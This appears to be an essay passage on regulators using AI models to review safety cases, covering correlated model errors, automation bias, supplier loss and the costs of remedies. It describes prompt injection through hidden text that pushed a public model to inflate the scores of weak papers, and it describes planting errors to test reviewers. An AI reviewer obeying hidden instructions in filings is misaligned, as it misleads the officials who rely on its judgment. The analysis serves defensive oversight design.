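Suppose five developers submit safety cases with the same subtle flaw, and a human reviewer has a 20% chance of missing it. If a different person reads each case and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five cases pass is about 0.03%. If one model reads all five and there is a 20% chance that it can't detect that kind of flaw, the chance that all five pass is 20%. Both arrangements make one mistake on average, but the single model is much more likely to miss the flaw across the whole industry.

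*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of shared errors. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. They rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But when two different models reviewed the same paper, their criticisms overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so adding a model from a different supplier brought less variety than adding a second person would.

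Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in scores, which correlated at 0.49 among AI reviewers but only 0.15 between AI and human reviewers. Human scores also predicted the final decisions better. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, but a higher AI score only 71%.

Variation among human reviewers also has a drawback, because it makes decisions depend partly on chance. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An applicant that lost its licence this way would have good grounds for complaint.

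### Officials who trust the output

An agency can ask staff to confirm everything a model produces, but automation bias weakens this protection, even among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

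Training people to use AI gives them only limited protection against its errors. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*), 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases. Those who received AI recommendations with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received sound ones. The trial was small, and a doctor working through a written case has less time and less at stake than an official deciding on a licence.

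Evidence from peer review is mixed. At AAAI-26, only 14% of reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. People may not notice when a review influences them, but the AI reviews also included no score or recommendation to copy, which could have limited their influence. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR 2024 in which papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. The analysts had to infer which reviews involved AI, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

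A regulator could copy AAAI's design and have its model list problems without grading the filing. It could also require officials to record their own view before they see the list. This adds almost no staff time on cases that a person reads in full anyway.

### When the supplier or the government walks away

An agency can also lose a reviewing tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

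The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A drug reviewer could lose a tool because of such a dispute without being involved in it.

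The court's concern also applies to licensing. A supplier that updates its model can change which filings the model flags, even if the supplier means no harm. The agency needs the right to keep using a fixed version and enough notice to test a new one.

The staffing formula can be used to estimate the effect of suddenly losing an AI reviewer. The agency in the earlier example handles 10,000 cases a year with 18 people and an AI reviewer. By hand, the same people could complete only about 1,600, and the staff who could have reviewed the rest would have left or never been hired. If approving a replacement took three months, 2,500 cases would arrive, staff would finish about 400 and the other 2,100 would wait.

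### Five remedies and their cost

The table adds each remedy to that 18-person agency, which flags 3% of cases and rechecks 1% of the rest. The hours are illustrative.

| Remedy | Assumption | Extra hours a year | Extra staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model from another supplier | Half the fixed hours again; also flags 3% | 9,000–20,600 | 5–11 |
| Planted errors | 300 test filings at 8 hours each | 2,400 | 1–2 |
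| More full human reviews, chosen at random | 5% of cleared cases instead of 1% | 7,760 | 4 |
| Cleaning documents before review | Half an employee, plus an hour for each of 100 odd files | 1,000 | Under 1 |
| A model that the government runs itself | Six engineers | 10,800 | 6 |

**A second model.** The cost depends on how far the two models flag the same cases. So does the benefit, because a violation escapes only if both miss it:

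**Chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

If two models each miss 10% of violations and their misses are independent, 1% of violations get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second model catches less than half of the violations the first one misses.

A second model is much more worthwhile for long safety cases. The scientists who rated the 2,960 criticisms took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. If three models each listed 50 criticisms of a safety case, checking all of them would take at most 24 hours, far less than the 400 hours a person might spend reading it.

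An agency can measure how many errors an AI reviewer catches by planting a known number in the material it reviews, whereas random audits find few violations. The AAAI-26 system found 64% of 783 planted errors. If an agency's model found the same share of 300, the agency would know the model's true detection rate to within about five percentage points. The agency could also plant false statements in the model's reports to see whether officials notice them.

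Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. At AAAI-26, a model created the errors and a model judged whether the reviews had caught them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 test with 91 real errors that the papers' authors had confirmed, and no model found more than about 21% of them. Differences in the models and kinds of error explain part of the gap between the two tests. An agency should still add any flaws it discovers in real filings to its tests.

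**Random human review** is the only one of the five that can reveal a kind of mistake nobody thought to test for, provided that the reviewers work without AI. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied ICML 2026, a conference that banned some reviewers from using AI and allowed others limited help. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used it anyway. The organisers caught some of them by hiding text in the submissions that made a model leave a trace in any review it wrote. They found 795 reviews that broke the ban (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

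An agency can supervise its employees more closely than a conference can supervise volunteers, for example by giving auditors computers without AI tools. But human reviewers also miss many flaws. In an earlier experiment mentioned in the ICML study, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. If officials were that bad at finding violations, doing five times as many audits would achieve very little, so the agency should test them with planted errors too.

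**Cleaning documents.** Software can compare what a person sees on the page with what the model reads, and pass any difference to an official. Wang and colleagues say that such checks block the common forms of hidden instruction, but not visible persuasive writing. A regulator can limit persuasive writing more easily than a journal can, because it can require applicants to submit figures and test results on a fixed form.

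**A government model.** An agency that runs a model on its own computers cannot lose it in a contract dispute, and nobody else can change it. The six engineers would be much easier to justify if several agencies shared them. The simplest way to get such a model is to download one whose weights are public, but developers can then download it too and practise manipulating it as often as they like. Public models were also among the easier ones to manipulate in the study by Li and colleagues. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small public model from March 2026, hidden text raised 56% of low-scored papers to a high score. Training the model further in secret would make practising harder, though Wang and colleagues note that tricks developed on one model often work on others.

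With all five remedies, the agency would need between 35 and 41 people instead of 18, still far fewer than the 111 needed to do everything by hand. For fifty safety cases a year, however, the second system, the planted errors, the cleaning software and the government model would take about 23,100 hours before anyone checked the criticisms, more than the 20,000 hours needed to read all fifty by hand.
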